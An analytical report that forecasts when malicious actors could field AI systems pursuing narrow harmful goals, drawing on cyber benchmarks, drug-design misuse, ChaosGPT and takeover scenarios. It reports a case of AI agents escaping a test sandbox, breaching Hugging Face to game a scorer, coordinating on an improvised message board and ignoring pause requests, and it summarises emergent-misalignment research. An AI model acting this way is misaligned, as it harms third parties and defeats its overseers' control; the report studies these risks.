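# When malicious actors will be able to build AI systems that pursue narrow harmful objectives

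## What the question asks and the terms it needs

This report is about when a malicious actor could build, retrain or otherwise obtain an artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues one harmful objective well enough to do great damage. The actor might be a state, a criminal gang, a terrorist group or a single person. Most AI forecasts address a separate question, which is when general AI will first exist, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can do. Governments and companies plan around those estimates.

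The malicious system could arrive before or after general AI, so a date for one does not settle the date for the other. General AI may first exist on the servers of one company that guards it well, and years could pass before a criminal gang can use anything like it. Alternatively, a system well short of general AI could be good enough at breaking into computer networks to cause a disaster. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that dangerous abilities may arrive before general AI, however it is defined.

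### Ability and objective

An optimiser is a system that searches for the outputs or actions that score highest on some objective. A chess engine, for example, searches through possible moves and picks the one its scoring rule rates most likely to win. It is less clear whether a large language model is an optimiser. In a remark in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger explains the related term "mesa-optimiser" as any learned model that runs some search or optimisation process internally. It is hard to tell from outside whether a language model does that. For misuse, the results probably matter more than the inner workings. If an attacker runs a model in a loop that tries a break-in, checks whether it worked and tries again, the whole arrangement searches for high-scoring actions, whether or not the model does so internally.

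People use "narrow AI" to mean either a system with narrow abilities or a system with narrow goals. A system can have one without the other.

| | Objective covers one outcome | Objective weighs several things |
|---|---|---|
| **Able in one field** | A chess engine, which aims only to win the game | A drug-design program that balances potency against side effects and cost |
| **Able in most fields** | A paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that wants only more paperclips | A general assistant that tries to be useful, truthful and safe at once |

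A narrow-domain system sits in the top row. A narrow-objective optimiser sits in the left-hand column, however broad its abilities, and malicious actors care about this column. A system can also change columns. If an attacker gets a general assistant to work on breaking into a bank and disregard everything else, the assistant serves a narrow objective during that task, whatever its developer trained it for.

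The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about a very capable AI whose only aim is to make paperclips, and which turns the earth, and then space beyond it, into paperclip factories. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* recounts that many readers took it as a warning that people might give a powerful AI the wrong instruction. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an AI whose internal processes settle on an arbitrary goal that nobody chose. Both readings concern accidents, whereas in the malicious case somebody deliberately tries to give the AI a narrow objective.

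The possibility of such a system follows from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*: more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and his examples of goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows some weak exceptions, since a system with very little intelligence might be unable to have very complex goals. He also argues that a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to recognise moral truths and act on them, in reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would do so. This dispute matters less here than it does for superintelligence, because an attacker does not need a superintelligent system. Two of Bostrom's passing remarks bear more directly on attackers.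 He thinks it is easier to give an AI a simple goal than a human-like set of values, but he warns in a footnote that the logical possibility of giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal does not make it easy in practice.

### The dates in order

Take one ability, such as writing working exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a break-in. Five dates matter for it:

- the clear warning, when evidence first shows that the ability is coming;
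- the first-existence date, when some system anywhere has it;
- the threat date, when a specified malicious actor could obtain and use a system that has it;
- the first attempt, when such an actor tries;
- the date by which defenders have their protections in place.

Helen Toner (2025), in her newsletter *Rising Tide*, calls the time between the warning and wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Sarma and colleagues use a coarser three-stage scheme for AI in general: the ability exists, then products and workflows use it widely, then society measurably changes. The threat date has no fixed place in their scheme, because a thief who copies a model from its developer's servers can have it before any product uses it.

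The sequence is partly under way with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model from the AI company Anthropic. By March 2026, according to NDTV's *OpenAI And Anthropic Develop Advanced AI Systems With Cyberattack Risks*, Anthropic had privately warned government officials that the unreleased model could make large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely. Anthropic announced it on April 7. Data Protection Report's *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026) says that in the company's tests Mythos produced 181 working exploits on one standardised task, while its previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, then ran Mythos on its two "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks. One involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take human experts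 about 20 hours. In May 2026 The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that the latest version finished that attack in six of ten attempts and was the first model to clear both ranges. So the first-existence date for this ability, or something close to it, is no later than spring 2026.

The threat date is much less certain. Anthropic restricted the model to about 40 organisations, and Data Protection Report relays an estimate that equivalent ability would reach the wider market, potentially including adversaries, within 6 to 24 months. Counting from the announcement, that means between October 2026 and April 2028. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, from July 2026, reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to develop models of this class within six to twelve months. That forecast is about companies rather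 than attackers, so it is not a shorter estimate of the threat date. Drew Dennison, technology chief at the security firm Semgrep, told SC Media that no open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) was yet close to Mythos at generating exploits.

The five dates can occur out of order. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now'* that the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned only in June 2026 that AI models specialised for cyber attacks were months away. By then, Mythos had existed for months. Attempts can also come before the ability to succeed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) quotes the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on the "unnerving track record" of terrorists and apocalyptic groups in attempting biological attacks, which mostly failed because the weapons are so hard to make and use. The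 paper therefore separates how often such actors attempt catastrophic attacks, how often they succeed and how severe the results are. Expected harm is roughly the product of all three. The threat date concerns the second factor. It is the point at which an attempt of a given severity would have a real chance of working, and it is little evidence of whether anybody would make one. The philosopher Toby Ord counts forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" happen among the common mistakes listed in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. A threat date is a "could" forecast, which does no harm as long as nobody reads it as a "will" forecast.

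Defences also arrive gradually. Anthropic's restricted release gave its chosen organisations a head start on repairs, but Data Protection Report doubts how much of the benefit will reach the organisations that most need it. On October 30, 2026, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI models had begun to materialise with a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some had named "Black October". His best guess was that efforts to patch the internet had accelerated, though he expected the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. Because "Black October" was a burst of disclosures rather than attacks, it is better evidence about the race to put defences in place than about any attacker's threat date.

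### One date for each actor and ability

Malicious uses of AI require different abilities, so the threat has no single start date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) treats criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical weapons as separate risks. A system that writes persuasive messages may be no help in a laboratory. Actors also differ in money, skill and access to data.

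The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a forecast in this form in January 2024. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* estimates the uplift to 2025 for each of three classes of actor in each of five parts of a cyber attack. Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the tools already available. "Lateral movement" below means spreading from one machine to others inside a network, and "exfiltration" means getting stolen data out.

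| | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals, hackers for hire, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
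| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The grid does not put threat dates in a simple order. The least skilled actors stood to gain the most in phishing and nothing in lateral movement. NCSC thought the strongest states were the most likely to build AI that could write malware that evades security filters, because some might hold enough malware to train a model on. The forecast period has passed, and the forecast was always limited by its assumption that no major breakthrough would come before 2025. But it was right to separate actors and capabilities, because the question of when attackers will have a capability can't be answered without specifying which attackers and which capability.

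### Four ways to get a system

"Build" is too narrow a word for how a malicious actor might get such a system. In testimony to the US Senate (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*), Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2023) said that even if responsible developers prevented misuse of their own products, bad actors could build their own AI from scratch, steal it from a company's servers, or repurpose an open-source model. If developers do not prevent that misuse, bad actors could also misuse a model that a company offers as a service.

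Training a system from scratch takes the most resources. In May 2025, NCSC judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that in the near term only highly capable states had the investment, training data and expertise to exploit AI fully in advanced cyber operations. It expected most other groups to use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. Retraining an open-weight model costs far less because someone else has paid for the original training, but the attacker starts from the best model that anyone has released, which may trail the frontier (the most capable existing systems). Stealing a frontier model removes that gap, but the thief must first get past the developer's security and then have enough computing power to run the model.

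To misuse an AI service, an attacker needs little more than an account and a way around the safeguards, though the company can notice the misuse and stop it. NDTV describes two cases where this has happened. In one, a hacker used Anthropic's Claude against Mexican government agencies and took tax and voter records. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group bypassed Claude's safety controls and used it against about 30 organisations. NCSC also expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on available models and sell the resulting tools to novices who could not do so themselves.

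For any pair of actor *a* and ability *c*, the threat date is the earliest date that any of the routes allows:

*T*(*a*, *c*) = min { *T*(train), *T*(retrain), *T*(steal), *T*(misuse) }

Closing a route therefore delays the threat date only if that route was the actor's quickest. Better security at AI companies would do much to hinder a foreign intelligence service that had planned to steal a model, but little to hinder a gang that was going to download an open-weight one.

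### Why the date of general AI is a poor substitute

It would be convenient to skip all this and use a forecast of general AI, of which there are many. The trouble starts with what they forecast. Sarma and colleagues describe eight definitions in circulation, which range from doing most economically valuable work to automating AI research itself. The dates range widely too, from the late 2020s to the late 2040s and beyond:

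- Amodei, whom Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes, expects AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030.
- On the forecasting site Metaculus, Sarma and colleagues report, the median for general AI stood at about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria that set a lower bar than many definitions do.
- Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, according to Forethought.
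- AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task.

The same survey gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later than its median for a question that many people would take to be the same. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, and Sarma and colleagues stress that well-informed people still reach very different conclusions from the same data. Even so, the date that someone planning against attackers picks from this list will depend mostly on which definition they use.

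Even if everyone agreed on a definition, a single date would mislead, because abilities arrive unevenly. In an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner gives several reasons. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It does worse where the relevant knowledge is hard to put into text, where opponents try to trip it up, and where the work is physical. If the same pattern holds for attacks, AI should be able to write exploits, which can be tested immediately on a machine, well before it can do the hands-on parts of making a biological weapon.

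*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, from the news outlet Transformer, goes further. It argues that if progress stays this uneven, the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. Mythos supports only part of this. It became dangerous in one area before anyone agreed that general AI had arrived, but it is hardly mediocre elsewhere. According to Data Protection Report, nobody designed it as a hacking tool, and its offensive skill came from general improvements in reasoning and programming. General progress is therefore still evidence about the threat date, even though the arrival of general AI is the wrong milestone.

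Transformer also reports Toner's suggestion that people think about "timelines till things get crazy" instead of timelines to general AI. In the talk itself, she asks how crazy things are going to get, and how soon. She had already complained, in *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, that the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) confuses more than it clarifies because experts use it so differently. Her replacement refers to what people actually worry about, but it is vague, as she more or less concedes when she says that one can use different metrics for "crazy". For malicious use, the metric can be whether a particular actor has a particular ability.

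Published forecasts of that kind cover only parts of the question. The closest is probably Amodei's testimony of July 2023. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI could supply the harder steps in producing biological weapons, and found that the systems of the day filled in some steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from this to a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, which could greatly widen the range of actors able to mount a large-scale attack. This is in effect a threat-date forecast, and its window closed in July 2026. It is hard to score because he gave no probability and made it conditional on the absence of safeguards, which Anthropic, for one, had begun to add.

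NCSC's May 2025 assessment is closer to being checkable. NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expected skilled people to stay involved. A year later, Mythos completed a 32-step simulated attack in most of its attempts. This casts doubt on the judgement but doesn't refute it, because AISI was still building ranges with active defences, and selected organisations had access to the model but attackers did not. An ability can exist well before its threat date, so NCSC may still prove right about attackers.

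Nobody seems to have published a date by which a malicious actor will obtain an AI system that pursues one harmful objective at catastrophic scale. Anyone who wants such a date has to combine estimates of how capable the system must be, how hard it is to direct at that objective, and how quickly the ability to build it will spread to malicious actors.

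## How general a system must be before a narrow objective makes it dangerous

An AI system that helps in an attack has to supply only the abilities that the attacker lacks. Suppose that a harm *h* takes a set of abilities *R*(*h*), and that an actor *a* already has the set *H*(*a*), counting staff, money and ordinary tools. The AI must add whatever appears in the first set and is missing from the second:

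*A*(*a*, *h*) = *R*(*h*) − *H*(*a*)

How general a system must be depends on which abilities the attacker lacks. A state weapons programme with its own chemists and planners lacks few, and a system competent in only one field might supply them. An untrained person lacks so many that a system supplying them all would be close to general AI. There is therefore no single level of generality at which a narrow objective becomes dangerous. This account is simplified, because abilities come in degrees, and an attacker who can plan one operation may be unable to plan fifty at once.

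### One field: designing molecules

The best-known experiment with a program of the narrowest kind began when the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, to give a conference talk on how somebody could misuse its technology. Ekins, the company's chief executive, wrote a paper about the experiment with Fabio Urbina and two colleagues in 2022, and reproduces it in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

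The company had a program that proposes new molecules and scores them with predictive models. Normally, predicted activity against a disease target raises a molecule's score and predicted toxicity lowers it. The team made predicted toxicity raise the score instead. In less than six hours on the company's own server, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the models predicted to be more toxic than the known ones. Urbina said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

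Nobody made any of the molecules. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, concludes that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect a drug-design program and how many candidates the search then finds, but not whether the new candidates are toxic. The review attributes the hazard only to the ease of redirection, which seems right about the software, but the danger to the public also depends on whether the designs work and whether anybody needs new ones. In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist von Csefalvay (2022) thought the alarm unreasonable because the world already has enough chemical warfare agents.

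His point is strong in terms of the formula. The program supplied a list of structures, but people chose the aim, had the expertise to alter and run the software, and judged which results were plausible. An attacker would also have had to make the substance, keep it stable and deliver it. Someone who can do all that could make an agent that chemists have known for decades, so hardly any capable attacker needs what the program provides. The uplift was probably small, even though the objective was extremely harmful.

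The design step has since become more accessible. *A case study of the application of AI* gave three drug-discovery tasks to ChatGPT, a general chat model not trained for drug design, and it proposed chemically coherent molecules with competitive predicted strength. But predictions can disagree badly. For one protein target, a simulation of how well the molecules fit suggested that they would act at roughly 10 to 200 nanomolar, while a statistical model predicted more than 1,000, or at least five times weaker. Only laboratory tests can settle which prediction is right, for poisons as well as medicines.

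The *HybridMolGen* paper, which describes a newer molecule generator, acknowledges that the same method could produce toxic compounds. The generator has mandatory toxicity filters, but the paper also promises to release the trained model, with code that needs less than 16 gigabytes of memory, so the filters would restrain only users who leave them in place.

Transformer similarly claims that a motivated expert with bad intentions would need only a model with powerful biological abilities, not general intelligence, to develop a new bioweapon. Because the claim is about experts, we can infer little from it about someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

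### Several fields: "disempowering" intelligence

A system could be able in several fields and still be far from general. The forum post *What is your timelines for ADI (artificial disempowering intelligence)?* argues that such a system might take over the world without being able to juggle or wash dishes in an unfamiliar house. It calls a system an artificial disempowering intelligence, or ADI, if it meets four criteria:

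1. It perceives its environment as being the whole world.
2. It tries to rearrange parts of that environment to suit some task.
3. This would cost humanity control of the environment if people did not intervene.
4. It stops people from intervening, by acting within the environment.

The chess engine Stockfish already meets every criterion except the first. It rearranges the board to suit its task and prevents a human opponent from stopping it, but it can act only within a chess game.

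Two of the post's hypothetical systems test this idea especially well. PoliticalBot can predict how human institutions behave and how to manipulate them by email, but it understands very little else. It takes control of institutions and uses them to get people to improve it. IndustrialBot understands energy, industrial processes and weapons, and it controls robots well, but it does not understand people or even language. To be safe, it assumes that humanity is a rational opponent with the opposite goals. It then treats the world as a strategy game of conquest and defeats humanity.

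One commenter replied that nearly all the examples contain intermediate tasks that need general intelligence or something very close to it. This looks correct for IndustrialBot. Assuming the worst about an opponent works in chess because the rules define every move the opponent could make, but no rules limit what an opponent can do in war. For instance, people could corrupt IndustrialBot's software. The post stipulates that IndustrialBot does not understand computer science, so it could neither foresee the attack nor repair the damage. It would also need robots that can fix breakdowns nobody has seen before, and somebody would have to give it its first factories. Each change to the scenario that solves one of these problems adds another field of competence, until IndustrialBot is no longer narrow.

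PoliticalBot has a better chance. The commenter allows that it might succeed by relying on people's more general intelligence, since engineers and soldiers would do the work that it cannot. But an email that persuades an energy ministry has to make sense to people who know about energy, so PoliticalBot would need passable knowledge of many subjects that it supposedly understands very poorly. Language models have this kind of broad, shallow knowledge, so a real PoliticalBot would probably look like a general assistant that is unusually good at manipulation.

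The objection loses much of its force when a person runs the system on purpose, because the operator can rent the servers, lie to the police and call a mechanic. A system can also do great damage without gaining permanent control. An attack on a hospital network has to finish before the defenders react, and it matters little whether they regain control later. ScienceBot, another of the post's hypothetical systems, makes something like a virus without considering the consequences. It meets the fourth criterion by accident, because people cannot stop what it made. A malicious group with a contagious pathogen would likewise not need an AI that could outwit the authorities afterwards.

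Another reply to the post rejects its focus on independent AI. It says that AI is much more likely to help very small groups of people exploit the majority, and that this would not require general AI.

### General agents with one goal

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take an action, see the result and choose the next action. In April 2023 an anonymous user gave Auto-GPT, an open-source program for building such agents, the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes the result as a modified Auto-GPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model and could browse the web, save files, run code and communicate with other agents.

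ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapon and found the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device tested in 1961. It then looked for followers on Twitter. According to VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, it also recruited a second agent to research weapons. When that agent replied that it was focused on peace, ChaosGPT tried and failed to persuade it to ignore its programming, then went back to Google. By the time of VICE's report, it had posted two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

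ChaosGPT failed because it could not carry a plan through, and its user gave it a goal but no further help. It had enough breadth, since GPT-3.5 could discuss weapons, psychology and politics. If a plan has 50 steps, a system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the whole plan about 0.5 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes it about 60 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the system never recovers from a mistake. Agents that notice and fix their errors do better. A modest gain in reliability can therefore make an ineffective system dangerous without any gain in breadth.

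By July 2026, agents could carry out a much harder task. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11 to 13. The agents ran code on 41 production machines, gained administrator control of one computer cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories and limited internal data.

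The research organisations METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI to examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on a message board they had improvised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, estimates in a summary with the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, accounted for around 5 per cent of the activity. An internal research model accounted for most of the rest.

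The agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company, for the sake of a test result. Many of them had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and only secondarily a search for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking up solutions. The two accounts are compatible, since different agents gave different motives in their written reasoning, and the investigators had to delegate much of their reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

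OpenAI did not intend the breach, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The incident is therefore evidence about what such agents can do, but it gives almost no indication of how often people will try to use them for harm.

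Experts disagree about how much the people involved contributed. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objects to talk of an AI acting on its own, because people switched off the safeguards and the agents followed a prompt. OpenAI says that prompt called for "complex attack paths". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, says the agents showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in a cyber operation. Both can be right, since people supplied a narrow goal, permission to hack something and a lot of computing power, while the agents chose the target, found the way in and divided up the work. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board during its active periods.

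OpenAI reports that the agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some drifted from their own tasks into collecting access and passwords for the group. Most already had the answer their task required but thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the operation gained them nothing.

An attacker planning a break-in therefore needs a system much more general than a narrow-domain one, though short of general AI. The agents read a research paper about their test, guessed which company might hold relevant material, wrote software and coordinated with one another. A program that could only exploit software flaws could not have done all this. An attacker would also have needed a model as capable as OpenAI's internal one, without its usual safeguards, and enough computing power to run it for a long time.

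### When people supply the planning

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that AI becomes an existential danger when one system combines three properties. It outperforms the best people at tasks that confer power, it makes and carries out plans, and it understands what gaining power over people would involve. A reply to this view accepts that all three matter but denies that the AI has to have them all. The reply goes:

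1. A catastrophe takes advanced ability, planning and strategic awareness, but these can be spread across a group of people and machines.
2. People and institutions already plan over years and understand power. They run factories and companies and fight elections.
3. Some people will use powerful new tools to gain power or do harm.
4. AI may become superhuman at particular tasks long before it can plan or judge strategy for itself.
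5. So a catastrophe becomes possible as soon as a sufficiently able system exists and the wrong people direct it, which may be years before any AI has all three properties.

A paperclip maximiser that is superb at industrial optimisation and does not anticipate being switched off would be easy to stop on its own. But if an ambitious person breaks the work into steps for it, hides it from the authorities and decides when to expand, the pair could do what one machine does alone in the original thought experiment. Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States built to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a real example of this division of labour, though without AI. The worm understood nothing, and people spent years on the planning and intelligence work.

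Premises 2 and 3 are hard to deny. One objection to premise 1 is that the group as a whole has all three properties, so the argument only moves the agency to its human members. That is true, but it matters for timing, because people can already plan. It also matters for prevention, because police can watch and arrest people, and a team that passes instructions to an AI leaves traces.

The weaker part of premise 1 is speed. Over the roughly five days that METR studied, the agents on the message board sent nearly ten messages a minute. No small team could have read them all, let alone directed the work. Human planning suits a slow operation such as Stuxnet, which depends on a few good decisions. In an operation with hundreds of agents, people could set the goal and step in occasionally, but the system would have to do the rest.

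The Hugging Face incident is also evidence against premise 4, at least for hacking, because the ability to plan arrived there together with the ability to break in. This makes the conclusion more worrying, since a system that can plan reduces the number of skilled people a malicious actor needs and leaves every such actor with fewer missing abilities. The agents conspicuously lacked strategic judgement. A person who knew how the scorer worked could have told them on the first day to submit their answers and stop. A malicious operator who knew the target well could provide the same kind of correction, so a mediocre human strategist with many capable agents may be more dangerous than either alone.

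A larger gap in the argument is that its three properties do not include the ability to do physical work. Stuxnet could do its damage as code, but a pathogen or nerve agent has to be physically made, which takes equipment, materials and tacit skill (know-how that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down). Planning and better design do not replace these. When every step has to work, an AI that improves an already good design adds nothing if production still fails, as it did in most past attempts at biological attack.

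A defender of the argument can reply that people may also do the physical work. A state laboratory certainly can, and so could a group that recruited a few trained specialists. But then the AI adds only a little to what already dangerous actors could do. The argument is therefore most convincing for states and well-staffed organisations, and least convincing for a lone attacker.

### Which harms could come before general AI

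According to Transformer, loss of control depends on general AI, but three other harms do not: a new bioweapon made by an expert, damaging cyber attacks at scale, and a dirty bomb built by non-experts with an AI's help. That seems roughly right, but how general a system must be depends on the attacker as well as the harm.

| Harm | What the AI would have to supply | What people would have to supply | Before general AI? |
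|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale break-ins and sabotage of computer networks | Finding and exploiting flaws, and most of the planning | Goal, computing power, some judgement about targets | Yes |
| Chemical or biological attack by a trained team | Design and technical advice | Laboratory, materials, practised skill, delivery | Yes, though for known chemical agents the AI adds little |
| The same attack by an untrained person | Design, planning, and a substitute for years of practice | Materials, access to a workspace, the physical work | Uncertain |
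| Seizure of power by people who already run a state or a large organisation | Surveillance, persuasion or hacking on a large scale | Strategy, loyal staff, physical force | Yes |
| Permanent takeover by an AI against organised resistance | Nearly everything | Little or nothing | Probably not |

The evidence is best for computer networks, because agents have already carried out most of the steps against a real company. It is still incomplete, since breaking into one technology firm and copying some of its code falls far short of a disaster. A saboteur would also need to know how to turn access into lasting damage.

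An untrained attacker might have to wait until after general AI, because a system that does most human intellectual work could still be unable to handle a pipette. It could coach someone through the work, or hire skilled people without telling them what it is for. Experiments are needed to find out whether coaching can replace practice, and the answer could change by many years when this attacker becomes a threat.

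Whether a takeover has to wait for general AI depends on how general AI is defined. If abilities stay uneven, as the essay *The Problem* also predicts for weaker AI systems, a system might surpass people at strategy, persuasion, programming and engineering but still fail at housework. That system could still be capable of a takeover. It would count as general under a loose definition that requires only most intellectual work, but not under a strict one that requires every human task. The commenter who expected real disempowering systems to turn out to be general was probably using something like the loose definition, and under that definition no one has yet described a convincing takeover by a system that isn't general.

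## How hard it is to give a capable system a harmful objective

An attacker who has a capable enough system still has to get it to pursue the harm. Many people assume this is the easy part. They argue that a narrow goal is simple to specify. For example, an attacker could want to disable as many hospital computers as possible, and a program could count the disabled ones. Human values are much harder to specify, because they cover everything people care about and people disagree about them. An attacker also needs no safety margin, whereas a company with millions of users has to worry about all the ways its system might misbehave. If they are right, a harmful system should be easier to build than a good one at any given level of ability.

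The scientist Michael Nielsen makes a similar contrast, which he calls the "fundamental asymmetry", in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He is writing about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. He thinks that understanding reality as deeply as possible is a simple target, whereas an aligned system also needs complicated guardrails that people would have to keep agreeing on. But this contrasts restricted systems with unrestricted ones. A system that answers every question truthfully has no harmful objective until somebody gives it one, so Nielsen's asymmetry supports only part of the argument.

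### Whether a harmful goal is simpler

A goal that is easy to describe can still be hard to train into an AI. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an AI could have almost any goal, but the thesis doesn't provide a way to give a system a particular one. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, so a system rewarded for each hospital computer that went offline might learn to tamper with the count. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored. An attacker would also have trouble noticing the mistake, since nobody can rehearse a catastrophe at full scale. He would have to train the system on a substitute and hope that it behaved the same way in the real attack.

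An attacker could skip the training and tell an existing model what to do. Language models can already interpret a request to take computers offline, because their developers trained them on huge amounts of human writing and then to follow instructions. This makes the attacker's job much easier. But it also weakens the claim that good goals are harder to specify, because the same model can interpret a request to help people without hurting anyone. With either request, the hard part is getting the system to act on it reliably in untested situations, and a short description doesn't help much with that.

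The claim about safety margins is true only of some attackers. A criminal gang does not care whether its system is polite or fair, but it does care whether the system attacks the gang's own machines, alerts the police or destroys the files it is holding for ransom. In some respects the gang needs a more reliable system than an ordinary company does, because its members may go to prison for a mistake that a company could apologise for.

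### Three kinds of attacker

An attacker needs intent alignment, which means that the system tries to do what its operator wants, whether the operator's aim is good or bad. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that deliberate misuse of general AI depends on it, because people can't use a system to carry out a plan if they can't get it to act on their goals. They add that alignment comes in degrees, and that a partly aligned system might be enough for a single catastrophic act. They also distinguish static alignment, in which the system's goals match the operator's now, from dynamic alignment, in which they continue to match when the operator's goals change.

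These distinctions matter because some attackers want a tool they can control, some want one particular outcome, and a few may not care what the system does as long as it causes destruction.

| What the attacker wants | Example | Alignment the attacker needs | What would ruin the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controlled tool | A gang that extorts money, or a state at war | Dynamic: the system follows new orders and stops when told | Drift, disobedience, exposure |
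| One outcome | A group that wants to black out one country | Static: the system has the right goal at the start and keeps it | A goal that is slightly wrong |
| Destruction of any kind | An apocalyptic cult | Very little, provided that the system does serious harm | Incompetence |

An attack by any given route becomes possible only once the attacker can both get the ability and aim it well enough:

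*T* = max { *T*(ability), *T*(aim) }

Suppose, for illustration, that from 2028 a gang and a cult could both obtain a model able to run a month-long attack on a power grid, but that nobody could keep such a model under control for a month until 2030. Because the cult wouldn't need to control the model, it would become a threat in 2028. The gang would need control, so it wouldn't become a threat until 2030. A group that wanted to black out only one country would become a threat sometime between those dates, depending on how easily the attack spread across borders.

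The gang could close some of this gap by giving the system short tasks, checking the results and correcting any drift. This would slow the work down, so it would suit an operation as fast as the one against Hugging Face badly. The agents in that operation also ignored requests to pause, which would be unacceptable to the gang but might not bother the cult.

The cult has a different problem, because a system with a random or confused goal is not necessarily destructive. An AI much more capable than humanity might be dangerous with a wide range of goals, since power and resources would help it achieve them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this argument is credible but not established. A weaker system would do serious harm only if it kept pursuing harm. So the cult can be careless about the goal it gives its system if the system is extremely capable, but it may have to wait longer for such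 a system than the gang, which could do its damage with a less capable one.

### Training on one bad behaviour

Experiments on "emergent misalignment" are the closest thing to a direct test of whether narrow training produces a narrow objective. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world. A copy they trained on secure code did not give such answers.

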